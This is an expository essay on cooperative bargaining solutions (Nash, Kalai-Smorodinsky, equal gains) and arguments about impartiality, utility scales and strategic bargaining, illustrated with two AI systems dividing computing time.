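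The proof sets both disagreement payoffs to zero and lets (c, c) be the highest feasible point with equal payoffs. The square with corners (0, 0), (c, 0), (c, c) and (0, c) lies inside the feasible set, since parties can throw payoffs away. The square is symmetric, so any rule that satisfies the axioms must pick (c, c) from it. By strong monotonicity, expanding the square to the full feasible set cannot lower either party's payoff, so each still gets at least c. If no other feasible point gives both parties that much, the rule must pick (c, c).

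Sometimes A could get more than c while B stays at c. Suppose a rule gave A this extra amount. We could then enlarge the feasible set slightly, so that the highest equal point is a little better for both parties than (c, c) but still worse for A than what the rule gave it. This new point is efficient, so by the previous argument the rule must pick it. A then loses from the enlargement, which strong monotonicity forbids.

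The proof never changes anyone's units, whereas the proofs for the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both begin by doing so.

Strong monotonicity is a condition on sets of payoffs, and its practical value depends on what the parties are dividing. *Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics* (1988) considers what happens when the supply of goods grows. With two parties and a single good, neither party loses from the increase under the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but one of them can if there are two or more goods. So if A and B share only computing time, Kalai's rule gives them no extra protection when the supply grows, but it might if they also had to share memory.

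The equal-gains rule also works for larger groups, where the Kalai-Smorodinsky axioms contradict each other. *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (Samet and Kalai, 1985) extends the rule to cases where any subgroup can make its own deal, and shows that, given some other weak axioms, only the egalitarian solutions are monotonic.

### Settling part of the deal first

Kalai also derived the proportional family from a condition on how negotiations proceed. Suppose the parties first solve a smaller problem, with fewer possible agreements, and use the result as the disagreement point for the full problem. The step-by-step axiom requires the final outcome to be the same as if they had solved the full problem at once. *Bargaining with an agenda* (O'Neill, Samet and colleagues, 2004) points out that this must hold whichever smaller problem the parties start with.

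The axiom explains why the proportions have to be fixed. A strongly monotonic rule could follow a curved path, raising both payoffs equally at first and then favouring A. But if the parties stopped partway and reopened the talks, they would start again at the beginning of the curve and finish somewhere else. They are only sure to reach the same outcome if the path is a straight line, because then it continues in the same direction from every point.

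Suppose A and B divide half of the computing time now and the other half next month, and keep the first deal if the later talks fail. Under equal gains, the first deal gives each a utility of 0.366, and the second raises both to 0.618, the same as if they had divided all the time at once. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions give a different final result if the parties bargain in stages.

| | A's final share, all settled at once | A's final share, half settled first |
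|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.607 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.578 |
| Kalai (equal gains) | 0.618 | 0.618 |

Under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, A would therefore want one negotiation and B would want two, so they could disagree even about the agenda.

This also matters when talks might collapse. Rachmilevitch considers parties who know that some agreements are possible and are waiting to find out about others. They would like a binding interim deal to protect them if negotiations break down, but may refuse to sign one that could affect the final terms. He requires that there always be an interim deal that is better than disagreement for everyone and leaves the final outcome unchanged, whichever agreements turn out to be possible. Among solutions that are continuous, translation invariant and never leave anyone worse off than disagreement, only the proportional solutions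 meet this requirement. Two heavily armed AI systems that used a proportional solution could sign a ceasefire without weakening either side's position in later talks.

O'Neill and colleagues found a way to bargain in stages without a common scale. The feasible set grows continuously, and the parties apply the Nash solution at each tiny step. In the limit, they follow a path that doesn't depend on either party's units, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution leads to the same path. At each moment, the parties' gains are equal when converted at the frontier's current rate of exchange between their utilities. If computing time arrives in tiny amounts, A and B split each amount equally, so each ends up with half and B's aversion to risk no longer reduces its share. But the result depends on the order in which issues come up. O'Neill and colleagues take that order as given, so the parties could still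 fight over it.

### What happens when the units change

Multiply all of A's utilities by two. A's preferences are the same as before, but equal gains now requires 2x = √(1 − x).

| | A's share, original units | A's share, A's utility doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Kalai (equal gains) | 0.618 | 0.390 |

If A really gets twice as much out of each hour of computing time, there is some sense in this, since A needs fewer hours to gain as much as B. If someone has only relabelled A's scale, there is none. A's choices between lotteries are identical in both cases, so they can't settle which one it is. (The rule also gives A a reason to understate its gains.)

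Halving A's utilities instead raises its share to 0.828, the same share as with weights of 2 and 1. Changing the units has the same effect as changing the weights. Symmetry therefore selects equal gains only once the units are fixed, and the choice of units can give A any share strictly between 0 and 1.

Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, traces this to two views of what utility numbers are. On one view they only represent preferences, which suits the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. The equal-gains and utilitarian rules need the other view, on which the numbers measure something concrete, namely willingness to pay.

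Research on AI cooperation often treats different parties' payoffs as if they were measured in the same units. In the altered concert game from Stastny and colleagues, the concerts are worth (4, 1) and (2, 2) to two friends. The utilitarian rule picks the first concert, and a rule that helps the worse-off friend picks the second. Doubling the second friend's payoffs makes the concerts worth (4, 2) and (2, 4). The game is now symmetric, both rules rank the concerts equally, and a fair coin toss is the obvious answer. So the original conflict between the two rules depended on the units. For a trained system, those units may mean very little, since multiplying all of its rewards by ten doesn't change which policy is best for it.

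Even when everyone accepts the scale, equal gains can look odd. Suppose A and B have 100 units of computing time to divide, with utilities of x and √(100 − x), where x is A's share. The Nash solution gives A two-thirds, as before. The equal-gains rule gives A only 9.5 units and B 90.5, because B gets so little out of each additional unit. One might see B's larger share under equal gains as proper compensation or as a subsidy for a system that wastes computing time.

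### When one party can gain very little

Suppose A can gain at most 0.3, while B can gain up to 1 without reducing A's gain. The equal-gains rule picks (0.3, 0.3), which wastes the other 0.7 that B could have gained. This outcome is weakly efficient, because no agreement would make both parties better off, but it isn't Pareto efficient. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both pick (0.3, 1).

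The usual repair, called lexicographic, is to equalise the gains first and then raise any party that can still gain without hurting another. That gives (0.3, 1) here, but the rule loses the properties that recommended it. Suppose new agreements become available, so that the parties can have any gains that sum to at most 1.5. The repaired rule now picks (0.75, 0.75). B's gain drops from 1 to 0.75 although (0.3, 1) is still available, so strong monotonicity fails. The step-by-step axiom fails too, since parties who had already settled on (0.3, 1) would divide the remaining 0.2 equally and finish at (0.4, 1.1). Without the repair, they reach (0.75, 0.75) whether they bargain in one step or two.

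Rachmilevitch notes that the repaired rule also loses continuity. Suppose the original problem is changed so that B's rise from 0 to 1 lowers A's payoff by a total of 0.001. The repair no longer applies, because B's extra gains now reduce A's payoff. Both parties get just under 0.3, so the change cuts B's payoff by about 70 per cent.

The waste is a problem only if B cannot transfer any of its gain to A. If B can transfer even a small part, both parties can gain more than 0.3, and the equal-gains outcome is efficient. Kalai's rule therefore works best where side payments are possible.

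### Candidates for a common scale

Money is the obvious common scale for systems that negotiate contracts between companies. But if both companies value money in proportion to its amount and can pay each other freely, all three rules give them equal profits, so a common scale is easiest to find where the choice of rule matters least. Willingness to pay is a more doubtful measure when budgets differ. A rich party will pay more for the same thing, which makes its gains look larger, so an equal-gains rule would give it less of what is in dispute, while a rule that maximises the sum of gains would tend to give it more.

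Systems that don't deal in money could measure gains in computing time or territory. Measured in computing time, A and B would each get half. But this compares how much the parties receive, not how useful it is to them. Suppose one system wants to preserve a single planet and another wants to settle as much of the galaxy as possible. Equal territory would give the first system a vast amount of space it has no use for.

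Another approach constructs the scale from the parties' own preferences. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) set each person's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1. They start from the argument that if preferences are the only evidence, one can judge how strongly someone prefers x to y only by considering other alternatives. This argument requires giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives.

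It is hard to decide which alternatives range normalisation should include. If the scale runs from the disagreement point to each party's best feasible agreement, equalising gains gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which is not strongly monotonic. A fixed, wider range would preserve strong monotonicity. But suppose A and B have one unit of computing time to divide, and each counts 10 units as its best possible outcome. Equalising gains on this scale gives A 0.916 of the unit. This is because the whole unit would give A only a tenth of the gain it would get from 10 units, but would give B almost a third, so A needs much more of the unit to gain as much as B. Range normalisation thus favours a party whose ambitions are hard to satisfy, and it favours A more as the imagined best case grows.

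Variance normalisation rescales the utility functions so that they have the same variance across all possible outcomes, instead of using only the two extremes. Treutlein considers it because Caspar Oesterheld had proposed it for cooperation between agents who can't communicate. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord have also defended it, showing that under strong assumptions of ignorance it gives every party the same chance of changing the group's decision.

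Treutlein's objection is that a party may do worse than it would with no deal. In his example, the first player can give up 1 to benefit the second by 3. The second has nothing to offer in return, since its only alternative action hurts both of them. The four possible outcomes are:

| | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both act for themselves | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first changes its action | −1 | 3 |
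| Only the second changes its action | −3 | −1 |
| Both change | −4 | 2 |

Treutlein treats the four outcomes as equally likely. Both players' payoffs then have the same variance, so normalising them doesn't change the comparison. The sum is largest at (−1, 3), an outcome the first player would be better off refusing.

This is a good objection to maximising a normalised sum, but a weaker one to the scale itself. The plain sum picks the same outcome, and the equal-gains rule would leave both players at 0 on any scale, because it never gives a party less than its disagreement payoff. The problem can also arise when a good deal is available. If the players had a fifth option worth 0.5 to each, the variance-normalised sum would still pick (−1, 3). A separate worry is that variance depends on how the outcomes are listed, so counting one of them twice would change the scale.

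The last candidate is welfare. When AI systems act for people, we can ask how much better off each agreement would make those people. That is hard to do precisely, but people make rough judgements of this kind all the time. How to apply welfare to a system that has goals of its own is much less clear. The system may not have any welfare, and if it does, its welfare may have little to do with its goals. For example, a system built to compute as many digits of pi as possible might feel nothing when it succeeds.

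### Does an arbitrary goal have gains of any size?

If that system bargains with one that wants to preserve forests, its choices between gambles could show that a second trillion digits matters to it as much as the first, but not whether a trillion digits is a larger gain to it than a forest is to the other. Asking how much it would sacrifice for the digits doesn't help, because whatever it gives up also has value only on its own scale. If preferences are the only basis for comparison, there is probably no fact for the other system to recognise about whose gain is larger.

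Judgements of fairness make it difficult for a fair rule to avoid comparing the parties' gains altogether. Suppose one dose of a drug could either cure one patient's headache or save another's life, and each patient's utility is set at 0 without the dose and 1 with it. The problem is then symmetric, so both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions select a fair coin toss. Almost everyone would reject this because one patient has far more to gain.

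However, the example doesn't favour equal gains. If saving the life counts as 100 times the gain of curing the headache, the equal-gains rule gives the dose to the patient with the headache 99 per cent of the time, because that makes the expected gains equal. Maximising the sum of the gains would save the life. So a common scale doesn't settle which rule is fair. Binmore and the economist John Harsanyi both compare utilities, but Binmore argues for equal gains and Harsanyi for the largest sum.

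It is also doubtful that the Nash solution avoids such comparisons. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* questions a textbook's claim that it does. Nash's own proof gives some reason for doubt, because it rescales the parties' utilities so that the solution becomes (1, 1), and in those units the agreement has both equal gains and the largest sum. In the running example, this treats one unit of A's utility as worth 0.866 units of B's. The feasible set determines that rate, so it would change with a different set of options.

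Someone who uses the Nash solution to predict an outcome, or to coordinate on one, can treat this rate as a by-product, but calling the result fair means accepting the rate as the right way to weigh one party's gain against the other's. *The Problem of “Utility Weights” in Group Preference Aggregation* frames the issue as how much relative weight each party's interests should receive, and a rule that selects one agreement as fair almost unavoidably implies an answer.

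Two AI systems might agree on a scale for comparing their gains without settling what those gains are really worth. This could work well if they already share a scale, such as money. But if they have to invent one during the dispute, they face the same conflict again. In the running example, every possible share for A corresponds to some choice of units, so A and B would be bargaining over the units instead of the computing time.

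## Does impartiality single out one rule?

The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and Kalai solutions all satisfy symmetry, and so does the utilitarian rule, which maximises the sum of the parties' utilities. Several economists and philosophers have argued that a fuller idea of impartiality leads to one rule, but they disagree on which one.

### Choosing without knowing who you will be

One way to be impartial is to choose as if you did not know which party you were. In the 1950s John Harsanyi imagined someone with an equal chance of ending up in each position, taking on that party's tastes as well as its circumstances. If this person maximises expected utility, they choose the outcome with the highest average utility, which is the outcome the utilitarian rule selects. In the running example, they have an even chance of getting A's utility, x, or B's, √(1 − x), and the average is highest when A gets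 0.75 of the resource.

The argument needs a common utility scale because the chooser must judge whether A's position, with a utility of 0.75, is better than B's, with 0.5. If A's utilities count double, the same reasoning gives A 0.94 instead of 0.75.

Harsanyi also gave an argument that doesn't involve ignorance. Suppose a group ranks lotteries by expected utility, and whenever every member likes one lottery at least as much as another, so does the group. Then, as Treutlein sets out, the group must maximise some weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, so it excludes very little. In the running example, the Nash agreement maximises a weighted sum in which a unit of A's utility counts as much as 0.866 units of B's. The Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement also maximises a weighted sum, but with 0.809 in place of 0.866.

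Ken Binmore starts from the same thought experiment in *Natural Justice* (2005) but reaches a different rule, because he doesn't assume that anyone will enforce the choice. Suppose the parties adopt Harsanyi's answer, and one of them then learns that it is B, who gets 0.5 while A gets 0.75. Nobody can make B honour the deal, so B can ask to choose again from behind the veil of ignorance. A can hardly call this unfair, having relied on the same device the first time. An agreement survives such requests only if neither party would gain from a new draw. This requires the parties' gains to be equal when measured on a common scale, which gives A 0.618 in the running example.

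Binmore accepts that the utilitarian rule would follow if an outside power enforced agreements. He and Harsanyi are therefore equally impartial and disagree about enforcement. AI systems that could bind themselves before learning which side they would be on could use the utilitarian rule. But systems already in a conflict know which side they are on, and they are not bound by a promise they would have made behind a veil of ignorance.

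Binmore thinks the common scale is supplied by each culture rather than a fact to be discovered. He thinks social evolution slowly adjusts it until equal gains on that scale give the parties what they would have got by bargaining face to face, which he takes to be the Nash solution. If he is right, the fairness norm eventually produces the same result as bargaining power would, but more quickly.

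### Equal concessions

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) drops the veil and tries to derive impartial terms from bargaining among people who know who they are. Each party begins by claiming the most it could get without driving the other below its disagreement payoff. These claims are almost never compatible, so at least one party must concede. Gauthier measures a party's concession as the share of its largest possible gain that it gives up. He argues that no rational bargainer would make a larger concession than it could expect another rational bargainer to make, so the parties should choose the outcome that makes the largest concession as small as possible.

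| | Share of its largest gain that A gives up | Share of its largest gain that B gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 25% | 50% |
| Nash | 33% | 42% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 38% | 38% |

With two parties, Gauthier's rule is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. He also restricts the starting point, so that a party may not count what it has taken by making others worse off. This is meant to make the terms impartial about how the parties reached their starting positions, as well as about how they divide the surplus.

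The argument's weak step is its measure of concession. Equal rationality implies that the parties should make equal concessions in some sense, but one could just as well measure a concession as a share of what the party is currently asking for. Suppose A proposes the Nash agreement and B proposes the Kalai-Smorodinsky one. A would lose 7.3 per cent of the utility it has asked for by accepting B's proposal, and B would lose 6.6 per cent by accepting A's. By this measure B has less reason to hold out, and repeated comparisons of this kind lead to the Nash solution.

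Gauthier himself switched to the Nash solution in a 1993 essay, accepting it as the outcome of rational bargaining. Twenty years later he again defended equal proportional gain, but as a standard for judging terms of cooperation, and he relied less on the claim that rational bargainers would arrive at it.

### Gains or sacrifices

Someone who looks at what each side gives up may reach a different answer from someone who looks at what each side receives. Nalebuff, in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, describes how his company once negotiated with a partner 2,000 times its size over $5 million in savings on ingredients. The partner asked for $4 million. Money mattered less to it, so it needed more dollars to gain as much utility. Nalebuff's side replied that if money mattered so little, the partner could easily give up $4 million. The first argument equalises gains and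 the second equalises sacrifices. (The partner eventually bought the company.)

This is a problem for Kalai's rule because, even if both sides accept a common scale, they still have to decide whether to equalise what they gain or what they forgo. In this case, switching from one to the other swaps the two sides' shares. Scale invariance avoids the problem here because it implies an even split whether the sides compare what they gain or what they forgo.

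When the frontier bends, the Nash solution has a similar problem. In Nalebuff's example, Abe and Bea divide a serving of broccoli. Bea wants all of it, and Abe wants no more than two-thirds. Each person's utility is proportional to how much they eat, up to the amount they want.

| | Abe's share | Bea's share |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum of fractions | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Nash's axioms applied to gains | 0.5 | 0.5 |
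| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Nash's axioms applied to sacrifices | 0.333 | 0.667 |

Nalebuff thinks an impartial rule should give the same answer whether it compares what the parties gain or what they give up. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does, because parties who gain equal fractions of their best payoffs also give up equal fractions. So does the rule that maximises the sum of the fractions gained, because it also minimises the sum of the fractions given up. Nalebuff then weakens independence of irrelevant alternatives so that it applies only when both parties' best payoffs stay the same. With the other standard axioms and a continuity condition, this confines the solution to the part of the frontier between the outcomes of those two rules. In the running example, that means giving A between 0.618 and 0.75.

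He needs a further axiom to pick one rule from this range. He suggests that if one party can help the other without losing anything itself, the other should reciprocate through some mixture of benefits and sacrifices of equal total size. This leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Changing the symmetry axiom to accept ties leads instead to the sum of fractions. Perspective invariance is therefore a reason against the Nash solution, but it does not single out one of the alternatives.

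It is also doubtful that the two perspectives deserve equal weight. The parties get their disagreement payoffs if the talks fail, but they can almost never both get their best payoffs. Nalebuff acknowledges the difference but thinks fairness can be judged from either starting point. He also points out that his sacrifice calculation for the broccoli makes the problem symmetric by adding imaginary options in which Abe does worse than with no deal. His weakened axiom doesn't allow such options, so under it the answer of one-third for Abe no longer follows.

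### A scale on which both rules agree

Harsanyi's and Binmore's rules both need a common scale, and they select the same agreement only on the scale used in Nash's proof. This makes the Nash solution a possible compromise between them. Lloyd Shapley used this idea in 1969 to decide how utilities should be compared, and Menahem Yaari presented it in 1981 as a theory of distributive justice.

| Value of one unit of A's utility, in units of B's | A's share, equal gains | A's share, largest sum |
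|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.828 | 0 |
| 0.866 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.390 | 0.938 |

When A's utility counts for more, A's share of computing time falls under the equal-gains rule but rises under the largest-sum rule. It rises because each hour given to A adds more to the total. The two rules give A the same share at exactly one weight on A's utility.

They cross at the Nash solution because of a simple condition on the rate of exchange between the two utilities. For gains to be equal, one unit of A's utility must be worth u_B / u_A units of B's. For the sum to be as large as possible, it must be worth whatever B loses when A gains one more unit, which in the running example is 1 / (2√(1 − x)). Setting the two equal gives

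√(1 − x) / x = 1 / (2√(1 − x)),

so 2(1 − x) = x, and x = 2/3. The product of the gains peaks under the same condition.

Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, reaches the same result from behind the veil of ignorance. Maximising average utility requires a probability of being each person and a scale for each person's utility. Making the worst-off person as well off as possible requires a zero point and a scale for each person. Garrabrant thinks we have some hope of finding the probabilities and the zero points, but no independent way to find the scales. Badly chosen scales lead to bad allocations under either rule. The utilitarian gives nearly all the cookies to someone who gets an enormous amount of utility from each one, and the egalitarian gives nearly everything to someone who can never gain more than a tiny amount.

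He chooses the scales so that the two rules recommend the same action. This is equivalent to maximising the average logarithm of people's expected utilities, or the geometric average of those utilities. With two equally likely people, this is the ordinary Nash solution. If the chooser is twice as likely to be A as B, A's share in the running example rises from 0.667 to 0.8.

The agreement between the rules shows only that such a scale exists. In the earlier example, a single dose of a drug could cure one patient's headache or save another's life. The equal-gains and largest-sum rules agree on a fair coin toss if curing the headache counts for as much as saving the life. Neither Harsanyi nor Binmore would accept that scale. Someone who thinks comparisons between people are meaningful should use the true scale, even if the two rules then disagree. The argument works better for someone who thinks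 there is no true scale and wants a choice that both kinds of reasoning could support.

*Fair Bargains* derives the Nash solution from a principle of justice due to Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen. Under this principle, one agreement is more just than another if it is better for everyone, either as it stands or after the parties swap payoffs in one of the two agreements. The paper shows that, among scale-invariant solutions, only the Nash solution never picks an agreement when a more just one is available.

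If we multiply A's utility in the running example by 0.927, the Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement gives A 0.573 and B 0.618, while the Nash agreement gives A 0.618 and B 0.577. Swapping the Kalai-Smorodinsky payoffs would give A the same as the Nash agreement does and B slightly less, so the Nash agreement is more just. This argument can't favor another agreement over the Nash agreement, whatever units we choose. Swapping the Nash payoffs leaves their product unchanged, so an agreement that gave one party more than the swapped payoffs and the other no less would have a larger product, and the Nash agreement already has the largest product possible.

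This is probably the most direct route from impartiality to the Nash solution, since impartiality seems to permit swapping positions. The problem is combining the swap with scale invariance. A swap treats 0.6 for A as interchangeable with 0.6 for B, which makes sense only if the units are meaningful. If they are, the test should use only the correct units, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement passes it in the original units. If they aren't, it is hard to see why swapping the numbers would matter morally.

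### Can an impartial arbitrator prefer a coin flip?

Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, objects to both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. Suppose an arbitrator must give an indivisible item to one of two people. Both solutions recommend a fair coin flip over giving it to either person outright. But if the arbitrator ranks lotteries by expected utility, the value of the flip is the average of the values of its two results. An average can't be higher than both values, so the arbitrator might be indifferent between the flip and its two results but can't strictly prefer the flip to both.

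The problem also arises when lotteries become available. In the concert game, Bach gives the two friends (3, 2) and Stravinsky gives (2, 3). Both concerts have a product of 6, so the Nash rule accepts either if the friends can't toss a coin. If they can, the toss gives (2.5, 2.5), with a product of 6.25, and the rule selects the toss instead of either concert. Peitler requires that any option that is best without lotteries remain among the best when they are added. He also requires that any lottery between two best options be equally good. Together with other standard axioms, including a weaker form of independence, these requirements leave only the rule that maximises the sum of the parties' fractions.

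Many people will feel that the coin flip is better because it gives both sides a chance, a point the economist Peter Diamond made against Harsanyi in 1967. Peitler answers that the coin's appeal comes from things the theory should leave out. People may care about the procedure, and feel better about losing a public coin toss than about being passed over. A coin also breaks ties and prevents a biased arbitrator from choosing a favourite. Peitler doubts that we would still give up consistency for the coin if an unbiased arbitrator flipped it in secret. He also notes that the American Arbitration Association advertises that its arbitrators find clearly for one party in over 94.5 per cent of cases.

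His alternative has a serious drawback for parties who need an answer. When two risk-neutral parties divide one unit of computing time, every division has the same sum of fractions, so the rule ranks an even split and giving one party everything equally. Peitler would allow a coin toss as a tie-breaker, but in this case the toss alone would decide the outcome. The other two rules select the even split without a tie-breaker.

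It is also unclear why two bargainers should have the preferences of a single rational person. Garrabrant treats the parties as agreeing on a policy, which can include a lottery, and *unpacking geometric rationality* argues that they prefer lotteries because their utilities are multiplied. But if a coin flip gives the item to A and the parties apply the Nash solution again, it recommends another flip, which B would welcome. They can therefore follow the policy only if they can hold each other to the result. The Nash solution thus faces the same enforcement problem that led Binmore away from Harsanyi.

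### Bargaining over the rule

If no argument convinces both sides, perhaps each should name the rule it prefers and let a neutral procedure settle the disagreement. Van Damme (1986) designed such a procedure in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*. Each party names a rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, and under which a party benefits when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. If the two rules select different agreements, each party demands the payoff its own rule gives it. The procedure then removes every agreement that would give a party more than it demanded, on the idea that a party which asks for a certain amount has accepted that it should not get more. The parties then apply the same two rules to the remaining agreements.

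In the running example, A does better under the Nash solution and B under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so suppose each names its favourite.

| Round | A's demand | B's demand | A's share under B's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.597 | 0.644 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.587 | 0.656 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.582 | 0.661 |

A's demand never changes because the Nash agreement remains available after every cut, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives the Nash solution keeps selecting it. B's demand falls because the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution depends on B's best possible payoff, which each cut lowers. The process converges to the Nash agreement. The same thing happens if A asks for more. For example, if A names the rule that maximises the sum of fractions and B names Nash, A demands 0.75 in the first round and 0.667 in the second.

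A party that names Nash can therefore keep its opponent from getting more than the Nash payoff. The opponent could remove the Nash agreement only by demanding less than that payoff, which would leave it worse off. So neither party gains by switching if both name Nash, whereas in the running example A gains by switching to Nash if both name Kalai-Smorodinsky. Van Damme proves that Nash is the only admissible rule for which, in every bargaining problem, neither party can gain by switching when both have named it. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, gets a similar result with a game that allows any number of parties and lets them name any rule.

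However, the cuts affect only rules that respond to options nobody chooses, so the procedure favours the one rule that ignores them. A different way of handling incompatible demands can favour a different rule. Suppose that when the parties name different rules, both receive the lower of the two fractions demanded, or the largest equal fraction available if they cannot both have that much. If both name Nash in the running example, B gets 0.577. If B switches to Kalai-Smorodinsky, it demands 0.618 while A still demands 0.667, so both get 0.618. Once both name Kalai-Smorodinsky, neither can gain by switching. If the procedure compared gains on a common scale instead of fractions, it would favour the Kalai solution.

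More refined procedures also favour different rules. According to *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003), Youngsub Chun modified van Damme's procedure so that only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution was optimal in van Damme's sense, but the modified procedure sometimes produced inefficient outcomes. The paper offers a repaired version that also selects the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* criticises both van Damme's and Chun's procedures and presents a variant in which only the equal-gains rule survives. All of these procedures treat the two parties alike, so a party that knows which rule it wants can pick an impartial procedure that selects it. AI systems that disagree about rules could therefore disagree about procedures too.

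### Impartial between agents or between goals

Everything so far takes the list of parties as given. With more than two, an impartial rule has to settle whether to treat agents equally or goals equally, and these can differ. Recall Treutlein's three parties, two of whom share a goal: the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives that goal half of the surplus, and the Nash solution gives it two-thirds. (The disagreement payoffs are 2, 2 and 1, so the third party gets about 1.33 under Nash. Treutlein lists 2.3, which must be a slip, since there is only one unit to divide.)

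On the scale used in his example, equalising gains would also give each goal half. Maximising the sum would give the shared goal everything, because each unit spent on it counts twice. Harsanyi's chooser would accept this because they would have a two-thirds chance of being someone who holds that goal.

Treutlein favours the Nash answer because the two allies would each have received a third if they had wanted different things, and it seems odd that they should get less between them because they agree. This argument is persuasive when the allies are people, since a million citizens who want the same policy have a stronger claim than one who opposes it. It is much less persuasive if one ally is a copy of the other, made the day before the talks.

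In the running example, suppose B makes copies of itself that all want what B wants, and each copy counts as a party. The Nash product then contains B's utility once for each copy.

| Number of B agents | A's share, Nash | A's share, Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.618 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.618 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.618 |
| 10 | 0.167 | 0.618 |

A could respond by copying itself, and the two could keep making copies until they had used up much of what they were dividing. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution removes this incentive when the copies have exactly the same goal, because they all receive the same fraction whatever their number.

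Counting goals does not protect against copying if each copy wants resources for itself. Suppose two risk-neutral systems would have split one unit of computing time evenly, but one of them first divides into two agents that each care only about their own computing time. There are now three different goals, and all three bargaining solutions give each agent a third (assuming that Kalai's rule measures gains in computing time). The two new agents together get two-thirds. So a system can also manipulate a rule that counts goals, by making copies that differ slightly in what they want.

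One repair is to use the weighted Nash solution, which raises each party's gain to a power, its weight, before multiplying. If B's ten copies each get a tenth of B's original weight, A's share returns to 0.667. The weights could be based on the number of parties at some date before copying became worthwhile, or on the number of people each system represents. In Garrabrant's version, each person's weight is the probability of being that person, as judged from behind the veil of ignorance, so setting the weights requires deciding how likely one is to be a copy.

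None of the three rules supplies these weights, and symmetry requires equal weights only after someone has decided who counts as a party. Someone who cares about welfare might give no weight to agents that feel nothing, however many there are, but a bargainer trying to avoid a war with those agents would have to take them into account.

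## Does strategic bargaining lead to one of the three rules?

Another approach sets fairness aside and works out what self-interested parties would agree to under definite rules about who can make which offers, and when. Nash proposed this in 1953, and economists call it the Nash programme. They describe the negotiation as a game, work out how rational parties would play it, and check whether the result matches a known solution. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) treats games and axioms as complementary, because axioms supply a simple formula and games help to show which disputes it fits. The paper adds that the games have little bearing on what a just agreement would be.

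If two parties who cared only about their own payoffs would end up at the Nash solution, neither would have to accept the other's idea of fairness, and each could predict the result. That could be an advantage for AI systems with no moral views in common. But it supports the rule only where the bargaining game resembles the real dispute. Nash thought the game should let each party use every essential strength of its position.

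### Alternating offers

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) presents the best-known bargaining game. Two parties take turns proposing how to divide one unit of something. The other party either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes the next proposal. They can go on for as long as they like, but each round of delay multiplies the value of a share by d, a number between 0 and 1.

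A threat affects the bargaining only if the other party believes it would be carried out. Suppose d is 0.9 and B announces that it will always refuse less than 0.9 of the unit. If A offers 0.85, B does better to accept, because getting 0.9 in the next round would be worth only 0.81 now. A therefore has no reason to believe the announcement. Rubinstein excludes such threats by looking for strategies that remain each party's best choice at every stage of the game, including stages the parties never expect to reach.

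Suppose that whoever proposes gets a share s. A party that refuses becomes the next proposer and gets s one round later, which is worth ds now. The proposer must therefore offer ds, and has no reason to offer more. So

s = 1 − ds, which gives s = 1/(1 + d).

When d is 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.526 and the other party gets 0.474. When d is 0.99, the shares are 0.5025 and 0.4975. The parties agree at once, and the advantage of going first disappears as d approaches 1.

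This derivation assumes that a proposer always gets the same share. Avner Shaked and John Sutton found a short proof that this holds in every equilibrium. Let M be the most and m the least that a proposer could get in any equilibrium. A party that refuses gets at most dM, so it will accept anything better than that, and m is at least 1 − dM. Refusing also guarantees it at least dm, so M is at most 1 − dm. Combining the two gives m ≥ 1 − d(1 − dm), or m ≥ 1/(1 + d). M is then at most 1/(1 + d), so M and m are equal.

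### Why the limit is the Nash solution

An even split between two identical parties doesn't favour any of the three rules. The running example does, because B's utility there is the square root of its share. If each round of delay multiplies both utilities by d, the result is:

| d | A's share if A proposes first | A's share if B proposes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.701 | 0.631 |
| 0.99 | 0.670 | 0.663 |
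| Limit as d approaches 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The limit is the Nash solution. Let a be A's utility when A proposes, and b be B's utility when B proposes. Each proposer leaves the other party just willing to accept, so A's proposal gives utilities of (a, db) and B's gives (da, b). The product of the two utilities is dab in both cases. Two different points on the frontier with the same product must lie on either side of the point where the product is largest. As d approaches 1, the two proposals move together, and they can only meet at that point.

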